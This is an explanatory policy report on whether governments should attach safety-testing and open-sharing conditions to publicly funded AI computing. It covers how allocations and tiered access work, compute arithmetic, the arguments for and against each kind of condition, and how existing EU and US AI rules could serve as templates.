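# Attaching safety and open-sharing conditions to publicly funded AI computing

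## What is public compute, and what kinds of condition can be attached to it?

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and provides to users it selects, who use it to train and run AI models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and data policy, defines the term loosely as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. This includes time on a state supercomputer, subsidised chips and vouchers for a commercial cloud service. "Public" refers to the source of the funding. A company may own the machines, and most members of the public will never use them.

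Governments seldom give public compute away unconditionally, but the conditions are usually light. Recipients make a scientific case at the start and submit a report at the end. Some proposals would go further and reserve public compute for recipients who assess, test, secure or restrict what they build (a safety condition), or who share their results, models, data or code (a commons condition).

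### Why training takes so much computing

A language model is, in its stored form, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training finds values for them. The software gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model guessed each next fragment, and shifts the parameters slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this until the model has been through billions or trillions of fragments, known as tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

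training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. One factor in that total is the number of parameters, which, according to Davies and Vipra, grew from about 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 175 billion in its GPT-3 in 2020 and 540 billion in Google's PaLM in 2022.

A large training run would take years on a single chip, so developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. GPUs are expensive, and Nagar and Eaves (2025) argue in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that universities lack the budgets to buy or rent enough of them. They estimate that the entire National AI Research Resource, the US government's pilot programme for researchers, has the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which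 they consider too few for the country's researchers.

Programmes usually measure the computing time they allocate in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British research funder, offers first-time users 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 chips for 100 hours. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol has 5,448 chips, so the full machine would use up that allocation in less than two hours.

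Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a fair assumption for recent hardware, the run takes about 42,000 GPU-hours. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times as much compute, or about 4.2 million GPU-hours. These figures exclude failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can add a good deal.

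### From the call to the final report

The British *AI open access call* (2026) is a fairly typical example of how applications work. UKRI offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, but no money. Each project could request an allocation (a fixed amount of computing time) of between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use within 6 or 12 months. By the arithmetic above, the largest allocation is enough to train a mid-sized model but far too small to train a frontier model.

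After the deadline in July 2026, UKRI checked that each applicant was eligible. Applicants then scored up to five of one another's proposals each, and anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. The scoring criteria covered fit with the government's priority fields, ambition, a demonstrated need for more computing, and the applicant's plan for handling ethical questions. Proposals fall into three tiers by score. The top tier receives computing hours first, followed by the middle tier, until the budget runs out. Officials draw lots between proposals that are too close to separate. Successful applicants receive an offer letter with terms, which they accept by logging in. UKRI and its parent department may still pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

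Other programmes vary the steps, and small requests move faster. UKRI awards its 10,000 GPU-hours after a light review by officials, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* promise entry-level users a start within two working days. (EuroHPC JU is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers; the AI Factories are its centres for AI work.) For bigger scientific projects, EuroHPC JU (2025) has a committee of scientists and engineers rank the proposals after fixed cut-off dates. Successful applicants get one year on the machine and must submit a final report within three months of finishing. In the United States, the Department of Energy's INCITE programme adds a second, technical review of whether the team can make use of such a large computer, and asks for periodic reports.

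Demand for public compute far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund, which the British government set up to back AI companies, received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI, running continuously without a fault, could supply about 48 million in a year. The applications probably overstate need, since applicants have good reason to ask for extra when compute is free. But demand this high still lets a government ask for something in return.

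### Four families of provision

How much a public funder can require depends partly on who runs the machine. Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four types and make this point explicitly only for the last, market-based provision. For the other three, the point follows from who holds the accounts.

The oldest type of public compute is the general-purpose supercomputer, which is used for climate modelling and physics as well as AI. The Department of Energy's machines are the standard example. The state has nearly all the control it could want over these machines, because it owns them and chooses the projects. Under the department's INCITE program, researchers get access only after their institution signs a user agreement with the laboratory.

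AI-focused machines are newer and consist mostly of GPUs. Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, is one example. Although a university operates Isambard-AI on a government grant, the state keeps some control over its use. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces the funder's terms, and users must not do anything that would put the university in breach of them. The university's *Access Terms* also let it halt any program a user has started if that is necessary to protect the system, other users or its own legitimate interests.

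Decentralised provision uses public resources to support networks of smaller sites. China's city-owned data centres are the main example. Each local government can set its own terms, so requirements differ from place to place. Where private firms own the sites, as in India's Open Cloud Compute project, public bodies have only the powers their contracts give them.

In market-based provision, the government pays part or all of the bill and a commercial provider supplies the computing. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises approved users who choose their own chips or cloud service. Britain tried a version of this in July 2026, when the *Cloud access call* offered credits to spend with approved cloud companies. Davies and Vipra judge that this leaves public institutions with less control over the infrastructure and what people do with it. The government can still decide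 who gets the subsidy, but it cannot see or stop a training run unless the provider has agreed to let it.

The families are starting to overlap. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU body and several member states will buy computing time from up to seven very large AI centres that industry-led groups will build and operate. The public buyers will have to impose any conditions on users through their purchase contracts with the operators.

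### Conditions and regulation

Conditions on public compute apply only to those who use it, whereas regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, applies to everyone within its scope. A company that dislikes the conditions can avoid them by renting chips elsewhere.

A condition creates a new duty only when it requires something that the law does not, but some terms of use for public compute simply require users to obey the law. Bristol's terms oblige users to comply, where relevant, with the AI Act and with any British law on AI. Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* likewise expects companies that use the AI Research Resource to obey all applicable laws, including copyright law. Clauses like these create no new duty, but they do add a second penalty for breaking the law. The operator of Isambard-AI can close the account of a user it reasonably judges to be in material breach, without waiting for a regulator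 or a court.

### Sorting the conditions

Conditions differ in what they govern and in when they apply. The table sorts terms that British, European and Indian programmes already use.

| What the condition governs | Before the computing starts | While it runs | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicant is based in an eligible country and passes due diligence | Only staff of the named institutions use the account | A group that files no final report may lose its chance to apply again |
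| How the work is done | Applicant explains how it will handle ethical questions | User follows security rules and shows that the method works | Final report on the project |
| What the computing is for | Project fits a priority field | Approved project only; no commercial use; no resale | No private or commercial gain from the research |
| What happens to the output | Applicant commits to publishing | Rarely anything | User publishes results and credits the machine |

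Conditions in the bottom row are the most common in real schemes. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing based on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found that the most common requirements were open publication and the use of particular licences. It also listed safety requirements. Profit-sharing and limits on later commercial use were rare.

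Existing terms sometimes conflict. Bristol's standard terms forbid commercial use, yet the *AI open access call* invites businesses and includes early-stage development of AI products in its scope. Presumably individual agreements settle which rule applies. Under INCITE, a company may keep its results private if it pays the full cost of the machine time. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, research access is free to any European organisation, including industrial firms, that does open science, meaning that the results become openly available.

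A safety condition belongs mainly in the second row. It can require a risk assessment with the application, then tests and security measures during training. It also belongs in the bottom row if it limits who may obtain the finished model.

A commons condition falls almost entirely in the bottom row. It requires the recipient to contribute to the digital commons, which consists of data, software, models and other digital resources that people share openly and maintain for common use. An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, whatever else the developer withholds. It is open-source if it comes with enough code, information about the training data and freedom of use for anyone to study, change and reuse it. Current terms for public compute often require less than either. Bristol's users must spread the "useful results" of their research, but a published paper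 might well satisfy that duty, and users keep the intellectual property in what they make unless otherwise agreed.

Timing matters because the government's leverage changes as a project uses up its computing hours. Before the project starts, the government can refuse access. During the project, it can withhold the remaining hours. UKRI (2025) did this in its route for mid-sized projects. Newcomers to the AI Research Resource had a trial month and got their full allocation only after showing that their plans were feasible and could scale. A safety check could be added at the same point.

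A recipient makes its open-sharing promises before it uses any compute, but most of them fall due after it has used all its hours. By then it has the trained model, and the government has much weaker tools for enforcement. The government can bar the recipient from future calls, as EuroHPC does for missing paperwork. The University of Stuttgart's guidance for its own researchers quotes the rule that one unfiled final report may disqualify later proposals from any member of the research group. A government could also write in a clawback, a right to recover the grant or its value after a breach. Or the operator could sue. The University of Bristol reserves the right to do so for losses that a breach causes it, though it is hard to say what the university loses, beyond some reputation, when a user fails to publish.

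## Who proposes such conditions, and what are their reasons?

Pressure for stricter conditions comes mostly from outside the organizations that run the computers. Researchers in AI governance began asking for safety conditions in 2022 because they expected models to become more dangerous as training runs grew. Think tanks that worry about the power of the largest technology companies began asking for open-sharing conditions about two years later.

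### Safety conditions, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 a US government task force was designing the National AI Research Resource. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, objected that its draft plans protected sensitive data but did too little about the risks of the models that researchers would build. The two worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford. The task force had already suggested tiered access to sensitive data, and they wanted the same for computing time, with stricter review for larger allocations. A researcher with a small allocation would describe the project and sign a code of conduct, while a team with a very large one might need an outside audit.

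They also suggested that the programme could expect anyone who trained a model on its computers to make the model available through a common platform. They had in mind structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without getting its weights.

Five weeks later Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, made the same case for tiers to a British government inquiry, to apply if it recommended a national compute fund. A group of AI governance experts also sent the inquiry a submission, *Future of compute review*, now in the University of Cambridge's repository. The group's tiers had a wider purpose, which was to have the government monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development generally, whoever owned the machines. The group also wanted academics to have more compute, especially for safety research and beneficial applications.

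The inquiry's final report, in 2023, proposed the AI Research Resource but gave the risks of AI one short paragraph. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. The five signatories were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge; Heim; Anderljung; and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in their own names, not for GovAI, and made four requests:

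1. Users who get larger amounts of compute from the AI Research Resource should demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review.
2. Companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them.
3. Compute providers should check who their very largest AI customers are.
4. The AI Research Resource should give academics controlled access to frontier models as well as machine time.

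Only the request for tiered access is a condition on public compute, and it fits the signatories' reasoning less well than the reporting duty does. They wanted to leave most AI research alone and focus on large general-purpose models "at leading companies". Those companies buy their own chips or get them through partnerships with cloud firms, so a rule for users of the AI Research Resource would rarely apply to them.

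The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) mostly surveys computing capacity in 55 countries, but it also recommends that advanced computing nations reward responsible practices with access to public machines. The institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, cites the risks that AI will be misused for cyberattacks, biological agents and mass disinformation, and that systems will not do what their developers intended. The recommendation does not specify any practices.

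*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a group that included Sastry, Heim and Anderljung, places these requests within a more general theory that governments can steer AI by choosing who gets compute and for what, including to speed up technologies that reduce risk. It suggests that subsidised compute should come with oversight even when the users are academics or nonprofits, because poorly overseen funding in other sciences has paid for unjustifiably risky research. It also suggests that a government could require recipients to open-source technology that helps defenders more than attackers, most likely in cyberdefence.

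Heim contributed to at least five of these six documents, as an author or, for the Tony Blair Institute, as a member of the steering committee. The documents come from one small circle of specialists developing an idea, so their number isn't evidence of a broad consensus.

### Commons conditions, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024 Eleanor Shearer, Matt Davies and Mathew Lawrence published a blog post, *The Role of Public Compute*, for the Ada Lovelace Institute and Common Wealth, a British think tank that works on ownership. They were concerned that public spending might only strengthen the handful of firms that dominate the market for AI infrastructure. In Davies and Vipra's summary of the post, public compute needs a broader framework of "market shaping" policies before it can yield real public benefit.

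Two white papers set out what a public alternative would look like. The Public AI Network's *Public AI* (2024) gives three criteria: affordable access for everyone, ultimate control by the public, and permanent public goods. *Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls for openly accessible compute, data and models, and for every initiative to serve a clearly defined public purpose. These are goals for a whole system, and a compute programme would still have to turn them into terms for its users. A company that trained a model on public machines and kept the weights to itself would leave no lasting public good.

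*Computing Commons*, published in February 2025 with support from the Mozilla Foundation, comes closer to proposing specific terms. In their third recommendation, Davies and Vipra advise governments to "explore conditionality for user access to compute". They tentatively suggest that facilities could require users to publish their findings and share trained models, while still letting them build commercial products afterwards. Facilities could also require responsible development practices and safety testing, with help from regulators and standards bodies. Davies and Vipra warn, however, that overly strict terms could deter valuable research.

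Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, want the British government to be more assertive, and list three things it could demand from companies that use its infrastructure: an ownership stake, the release of privately held datasets into a commons, and open-source models. The article's web page is dated June 2026, but the article addresses the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, so it belongs with *Computing Commons* rather than with newer proposals. Shearer and Davies also want public compute to favour small organisations, independent researchers, public bodies and nonprofits. Choosing these recipients might have some of the same effect as a condition, since a university lab has less reason than a company to keep its model secret.

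### Risk grows with compute

Heim and Anderljung's case for tiered access has three premises and a conclusion:

- Models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute.
- More capable models have more uses, harmful as well as beneficial, and it is hard to predict which uses will follow.
- A funder knows how much compute it is granting before a project starts.
- Therefore a funder should review a project more closely the more compute it grants.

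The first premise holds well as a tendency within one kind of model, but is much weaker across kinds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance at its task with far less compute than a large language model needs. Specialised models can also be dangerous. Heim and Anderljung describe a group of scientists who used their own drug-discovery model to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. It proposed several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A review that depends only on GPU-hours could miss such a project. Heim and Anderljung accept this, and suggest different thresholds for different fields and stricter rules for high-risk uses such as health care.

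Defining what counts as a lot of compute is harder. In 2022 they gave Google's PaLM as an example of a state-of-the-art model. Google trained its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The largest allocation in UKRI's 2026 call is 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A British research team can therefore now apply for nearly as much free compute as Google used to train its best language model of 2022.

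Whether that team belongs in the top tier depends on how the funder sets the threshold. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting thresholds as a fraction of the compute that state-of-the-art systems use. By that measure the team has dropped to a low tier, because those systems now use more compute. A fixed threshold near PaLM's level would put it close to the top. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the funder's worry is that only the most capable model of the day brings new risks. If the worry is a particular ability that is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold should stay fixed or even fall, since developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance.

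The argument supports a safety condition but not a commons condition. It may even count against a commons condition, because once anyone can download a model, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or cut off those who misuse it. Heim and Anderljung preferred structured access for this reason.

### The public paid

Commons conditions rest mainly on an argument about fairness:

- Taxpayers pay for compute that a company would otherwise have to buy.
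- Without conditions, the company can keep the resulting model and all the income from it.
- People who fund an investment should share in its returns.
- Therefore a company that uses public compute should give something back.

Davies and Vipra call the danger in the second premise "value capture", meaning that private interests take most of the benefit of a public investment. This can happen while a firm uses the machines or later, when someone commercialises the research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a related view, that humanity as a whole created the text and images on which developers train their models and so deserves a share of the benefits. On that view, a company owes the public something even if it paid for its own chips.

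This way of thinking comes from industrial policy. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik set it out in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), which classifies the terms that governments attach to subsidies, loans and other help for firms. Their taxonomy covers four aspects of a condition:

- **The behaviour it targets.** The state may want fair and affordable access to the product, a change in the direction of the firm's work (towards lower emissions, for example), a share of the profits, or reinvestment of those profits in productive activity such as research and training.
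- **How firm it is.** A government can fix the terms in advance for everyone, or negotiate them with each firm and revise them as it learns.
- **How the two sides share risks and rewards.** If the state bears part of the loss when a project fails, it can claim part of the gain when one succeeds.
- **How the state checks performance.** This takes measurable targets, monitoring and evaluation.

For compute, a duty to release a model is an access condition. Requirements to serve a priority field or to test for safety concern direction. The ownership stakes that Shearer and Davies propose would be a form of profit-sharing. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, has applied similar reasoning to public data. It suggests that companies could return cleaned-up versions of the data they use, open some of their own data in exchange, or provide the public with compute.

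Existing compute programmes use only a small part of this range. Davies and Vipra interviewed policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, who reported that most jurisdictions were actively exploring conditions on use. Programmes preferred publication and licence terms to profit-sharing or equity, which Davies and Vipra attributed to the programmes' focus on basic research. This is plausible, since a physics group has papers to share but usually no profits. The ranking comes from interviews rather than a count of contracts, so there are no percentages to go with it. Davies and Vipra also found that specific mechanisms against value capture were underdeveloped, and thought that many of the right policy tools belong to research funders, universities and regulators.

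A defender of unconditional grants can reply that the public already gets a return, because successful companies hire people and pay tax. On this view, a subsidy that helps a firm grow will pay for itself. Shearer and Davies find this no more credible than earlier promises that a booming finance sector would bring inclusive growth. They argue that AI companies cluster in a few places and employ small numbers of highly skilled people. Neither side offers figures for a compute programme, so the dispute is still about what usually happens in similar industries.

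Even if the argument succeeds, the government still has to decide what the company should give back. An open model is free to everyone, including foreign competitors and the dominant firms that Shearer and Davies want to weaken. An equity stake returns money to the taxpayers who paid, but a company whose value lies in a closed model will want to keep it closed. If a government asks for both, the open release may lower the value of its shares.

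### Influence without a new law

The last argument is about means, and authors usually leave it half-stated:

- Governments want AI developers to do things that the law does not yet require.
- Legislation takes years and may fail.
- A government can set terms for something it gives away, and applicants are free to refuse.
- Therefore a government can use public compute to change developers' behaviour without passing a law.

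The Tony Blair Institute comes close to this in proposing to reward responsible practices "in exchange for access". Heim and Anderljung hoped that the US programme would help write guidelines for responsible AI, enforce them on its own users and so set a standard for the field.

By itself, this argument supports neither kind of condition, because it shows how a government could get what it wants but not why it should want it. Someone who accepts the argument from risk can use this one to justify safety tests, and someone who accepts the argument from fairness can use it to justify open release. A minister who disliked a line of research could just as easily use it to deny that research compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that more central authority over compute concentrates power, which officials and companies may try to use for their own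 ends. A legislature that has rejected a duty might also object if an agency imposes it through a user agreement. And the third premise is weak if applicants can easily get compute elsewhere, because the government then has little bargaining power.

### The case against conditions

Many research supercomputing centres already follow a simpler rule, which is to give computing time to the best science. Scientists can judge whether a method is sound and whether a team can make use of a large machine, but they have no special skill in predicting what strangers will do with a finished model. Heim and Anderljung agree that such predictions are difficult, and conclude that a funder should use compute as a rough stand-in for impact. A defender of pure merit review can instead conclude that funders should leave these judgments to regulators. However, a scientifically excellent proposal can still be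 reckless, and a regulator may have no power over research that nobody has put on the market. AI programmes have already moved some way from pure merit review. For its 2026 call, for example, UKRI scores applicants' plans for handling ethical questions.

Others doubt that the state should provide compute at all. Heim and Anderljung asked the British inquiry to consider giving researchers money that they could spend on staff, data or compute, arguing that researchers probably know their own needs better than a central planner does. Many economists likewise prefer cash to help in kind, at least in theory. Heim and Anderljung also gave reasons for providing compute directly. University purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy, academics may lean towards theoretical questions and spend too little on it, and a national buyer can negotiate better prices. A cash grant can carry conditions too,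 so the objection is more to the form of the help than to the conditions. But cash would weaken a safety condition in one respect, because an operator can stop a program on its own machine, whereas a funder that has already paid out a grant has to ask for its money back.

Conditions also create practical difficulties for small companies. The experts whom Davies and Vipra interviewed thought that AI-focused projects often need flexible, on-demand access and that bidding for time on a large shared system suits them badly. Even a few GPUs can help a start-up a lot. Each form and audit costs roughly the same whether the applicant has five employees or five thousand, so uniform conditions most burden the firms that public compute is meant to help. Tiered access would solve much of this problem for safety conditions, because small projects would need little more than a statement of purpose and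 a code of conduct. It would not help a start-up whose only valuable asset is the model that a commons condition would oblige it to publish.

The most radical objection is to judging applicants' worthiness at all. *What research commons can learn from UBI* compares shared research infrastructure with universal basic income, which pays everyone the same without asking whether they deserve it. The proposal concerns philanthropic money for AI safety research, but the reasoning also applies to public compute. A funder would limit how much each person gets and let them decide how to use it, hoping to support people with good ideas who would never have applied for a grant. If the shares are small enough, nobody can do much damage with one. However, most of the compute may still go to projects unrelated to the purpose it was bought for. Small shares also rule out large training runs, so a programme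 meant to support those has to choose between applicants somehow.

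## How would a safety condition work?

Most proposals for a safety condition rely on tiered access, in which the amount of compute an applicant requests determines their tier, and the tier determines their safety duties. Heim and Anderljung described the lowest and highest tiers in their advice on the US National AI Research Resource, but left the middle tiers and all the numbers to the programme's designers.

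### Converting GPU-hours into a tier

GPU-hours are a poor basis for tiers because a newer chip does several times as much work in an hour as an older one. A funder can convert them to FLOP with a formula that the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply with the AI Act:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

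Suppose a university group asks for 2 million GPU-hours on A100 chips to train a language model. With 2,000 chips, the work would take about six weeks. NVIDIA, the manufacturer, rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second in the number formats that developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilisation, the allocation comes to:

2,000,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²³ FLOP

Applicants could easily enter the wrong peak speed, so the application form should state which figure to use. NVIDIA also lists 624 trillion for the same chip, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the calculations, and most training runs do not use that shortcut. The type of chip matters even more. On H100s, which the European Commission takes to have a peak of 989 trillion, the same 2 million hours would yield about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times as much.

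Reviewers can also estimate the computation from the group's description of its model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 15 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens also needs 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the application described a model that needed only a fifth of that, reviewers would have reason to ask about the other 1.6 million hours. The group might have a good reason for requesting them, such as preliminary experiments, or it might be planning a second model it has not mentioned.

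The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and expects companies to make them before the main training run starts. It doesn't count compute that developers use for safety tests or exploratory research. A funder should do the same, because otherwise a group that planned thorough testing might end up in a higher tier.

EU law offers two ready-made thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 22 million A100-hours. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) still gave this as the current figure in September 2026. The Commission's guidelines add a lower, indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, or about 220,000 A100-hours. Above it, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images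 or video from text. The university group's model would use nine times the compute of the lower threshold and less than a tenth of the upper one.

Neither threshold would sort applicants to a national programme very well. On Isambard-AI's faster chips, the allocations in UKRI's 2026 call come to roughly 7 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A project that put its whole allocation into one language model would pass the lower threshold at about 70,000 hours, and even the largest allocation would stay well below the upper one. If UKRI adopted the EU's numbers, almost all applicants would fall into the middle tier, so it would need at least one more threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP.

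### What the recipient would owe

Besides the project description and code of conduct, Heim and Anderljung would subject bottom-tier projects only to spot checks on whether the group was using its computing hours for the stated purpose. Top-tier projects would follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST was still preparing when they wrote. These projects would also go through an extended review and need a policy on how the team would publish and use the model. To find risks that the team had missed, the programme could require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It could also give a few dozen researchers early access and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

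The university group would fall somewhere in between. The following duties would be reasonable for a project of its size:

| Duty | When it applies | What the group provides | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | With the application | An account of what the model may be able to do and who might misuse it | The funder's reviewers, with specialists in fields such as biology |
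| Dangerous-capability tests | During training and before release | Test results and access to the model | A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or a private evaluator |
| Security of the weights | From the first saved copy onwards | A storage plan and a list of people with access | The operator at first, then an outside security auditor |
| Release plan | With the application, then again before release | The intended form of release and the results that would change it | The funder, by comparing the plan with the test results |
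| Incident reports | After release | Prompt notice of theft, serious misuse or failure | The funder, but only if it hears about the incident |

UKRI has applicants score one another, which would work badly for the risk assessment. Applicants compete for the same computing hours, so each would benefit from rating the others' projects as dangerous.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help someone break into computer systems, or copy itself without human help. Testers can run them on saved copies of the model while training continues. The funder might release the first 500,000 GPU-hours, wait for the results on the copy saved at that point, and then release the rest. A clean result a quarter of the way through does not guarantee one at the end, so the group would have to repeat the tests on the finished model.

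Weights are easiest to secure while they are on the operator's supercomputer. At two bytes per parameter, the group's finished model is a 30-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick, and the operator has no control over copies the group takes away. A security duty that covered only the supercomputer would end just as the model became worth stealing, so the duty has to cover the group's own servers too.

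In its release plan, the group should commit in advance to what it will do if the test results are bad, such as offering the model through a controlled service instead of publishing the weights. Heim and Anderljung recommended in their British submission that any compute fund include the infrastructure to host models this way. The host of a drug-discovery model, for example, could block every molecule whose predicted toxicity exceeded a set level.

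Incident reporting is the weakest of the five duties. By the time something goes wrong, the group has already used its computing hours, so a report can only embarrass it. A strict deadline makes little difference if nobody outside the group knows there was an incident. Protecting whistleblowers would probably help more.

### Borrowing an existing standard

A funder can start from versions of these duties that governments have already written for large developers. The most detailed is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind it.

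Under the code, a company first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the protections required at each level. It runs lighter tests at set points in development, which it can define by the amount of training compute used so far. Before release it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. The company must send an unredacted copy of the framework to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, within five business days of completing it. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

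A funder should be careful about treating a signature on the code as proof of good practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that adhering to the code creates a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, contradicts this. Only formal European standards can create that presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

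American rules are newer and mostly shorter. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the duties of large frontier developers under the New York law and California's SB 53, which also provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits. At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to deadlines for carrying out the accord.

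| Standard | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Risk framework, tests, security, incident reports | Independent evaluators, with exemptions |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | Published framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No annual audit |
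| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the California and New York laws | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Internal safety team by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due a month later | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

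For a company already bound by these rules, a matching condition adds little except the risk of losing its computing hours, which is minor next to the penalties the EU can impose. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

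Most of these rules, however, do not reach typical users of public compute. Universities and most start-ups do not have $500 million in sales. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Isambard-AI would perform only about 7 × 10²⁵ if it spent an entire year training a single model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. A group that trained a powerful model and never sold it could therefore stay outside the Act, and a condition on its compute could be the only safety rule it had to follow.

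A condition can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company that signed the White House accord failed to hire an auditor, it would mainly suffer bad publicity. If the same promise were a term of its compute agreement, the funder could withhold the company's remaining computing hours. The funder could also ask to see the auditor's report, which the company might otherwise keep private.

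But these standards are designed for companies with compliance departments. A ten-person laboratory could not maintain a full risk framework and reassess it every 12 months, as the EU code requires. The code allows simpler procedures for small firms, but a funder would do better to borrow individual parts of the standards. Tests at set points in training and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would both suit the university group. The full framework makes sense only for the few largest projects.

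### When compute is a bad guide

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time because developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its example is the cost of running a model on test questions, so the figure does not transfer directly to training, but training a model to a given level of performance is also getting cheaper.

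Legislators are slow to respond to such changes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A compute funder can adapt more easily because it can set new thresholds with every call for applications.

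Toh and Jain propose that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". Using a lot of compute can move a project into a higher tier, but using little is not enough to place it in a low one. Their scheme also considers the system's capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The project goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates. The scheme governs who may use a finished model, but a funder could follow the same rule. Its safety condition would then cover a small model for designing toxins. The EU's lower threshold would probably not cover such a model of any size, because it applies only to models that generate language, images or video.

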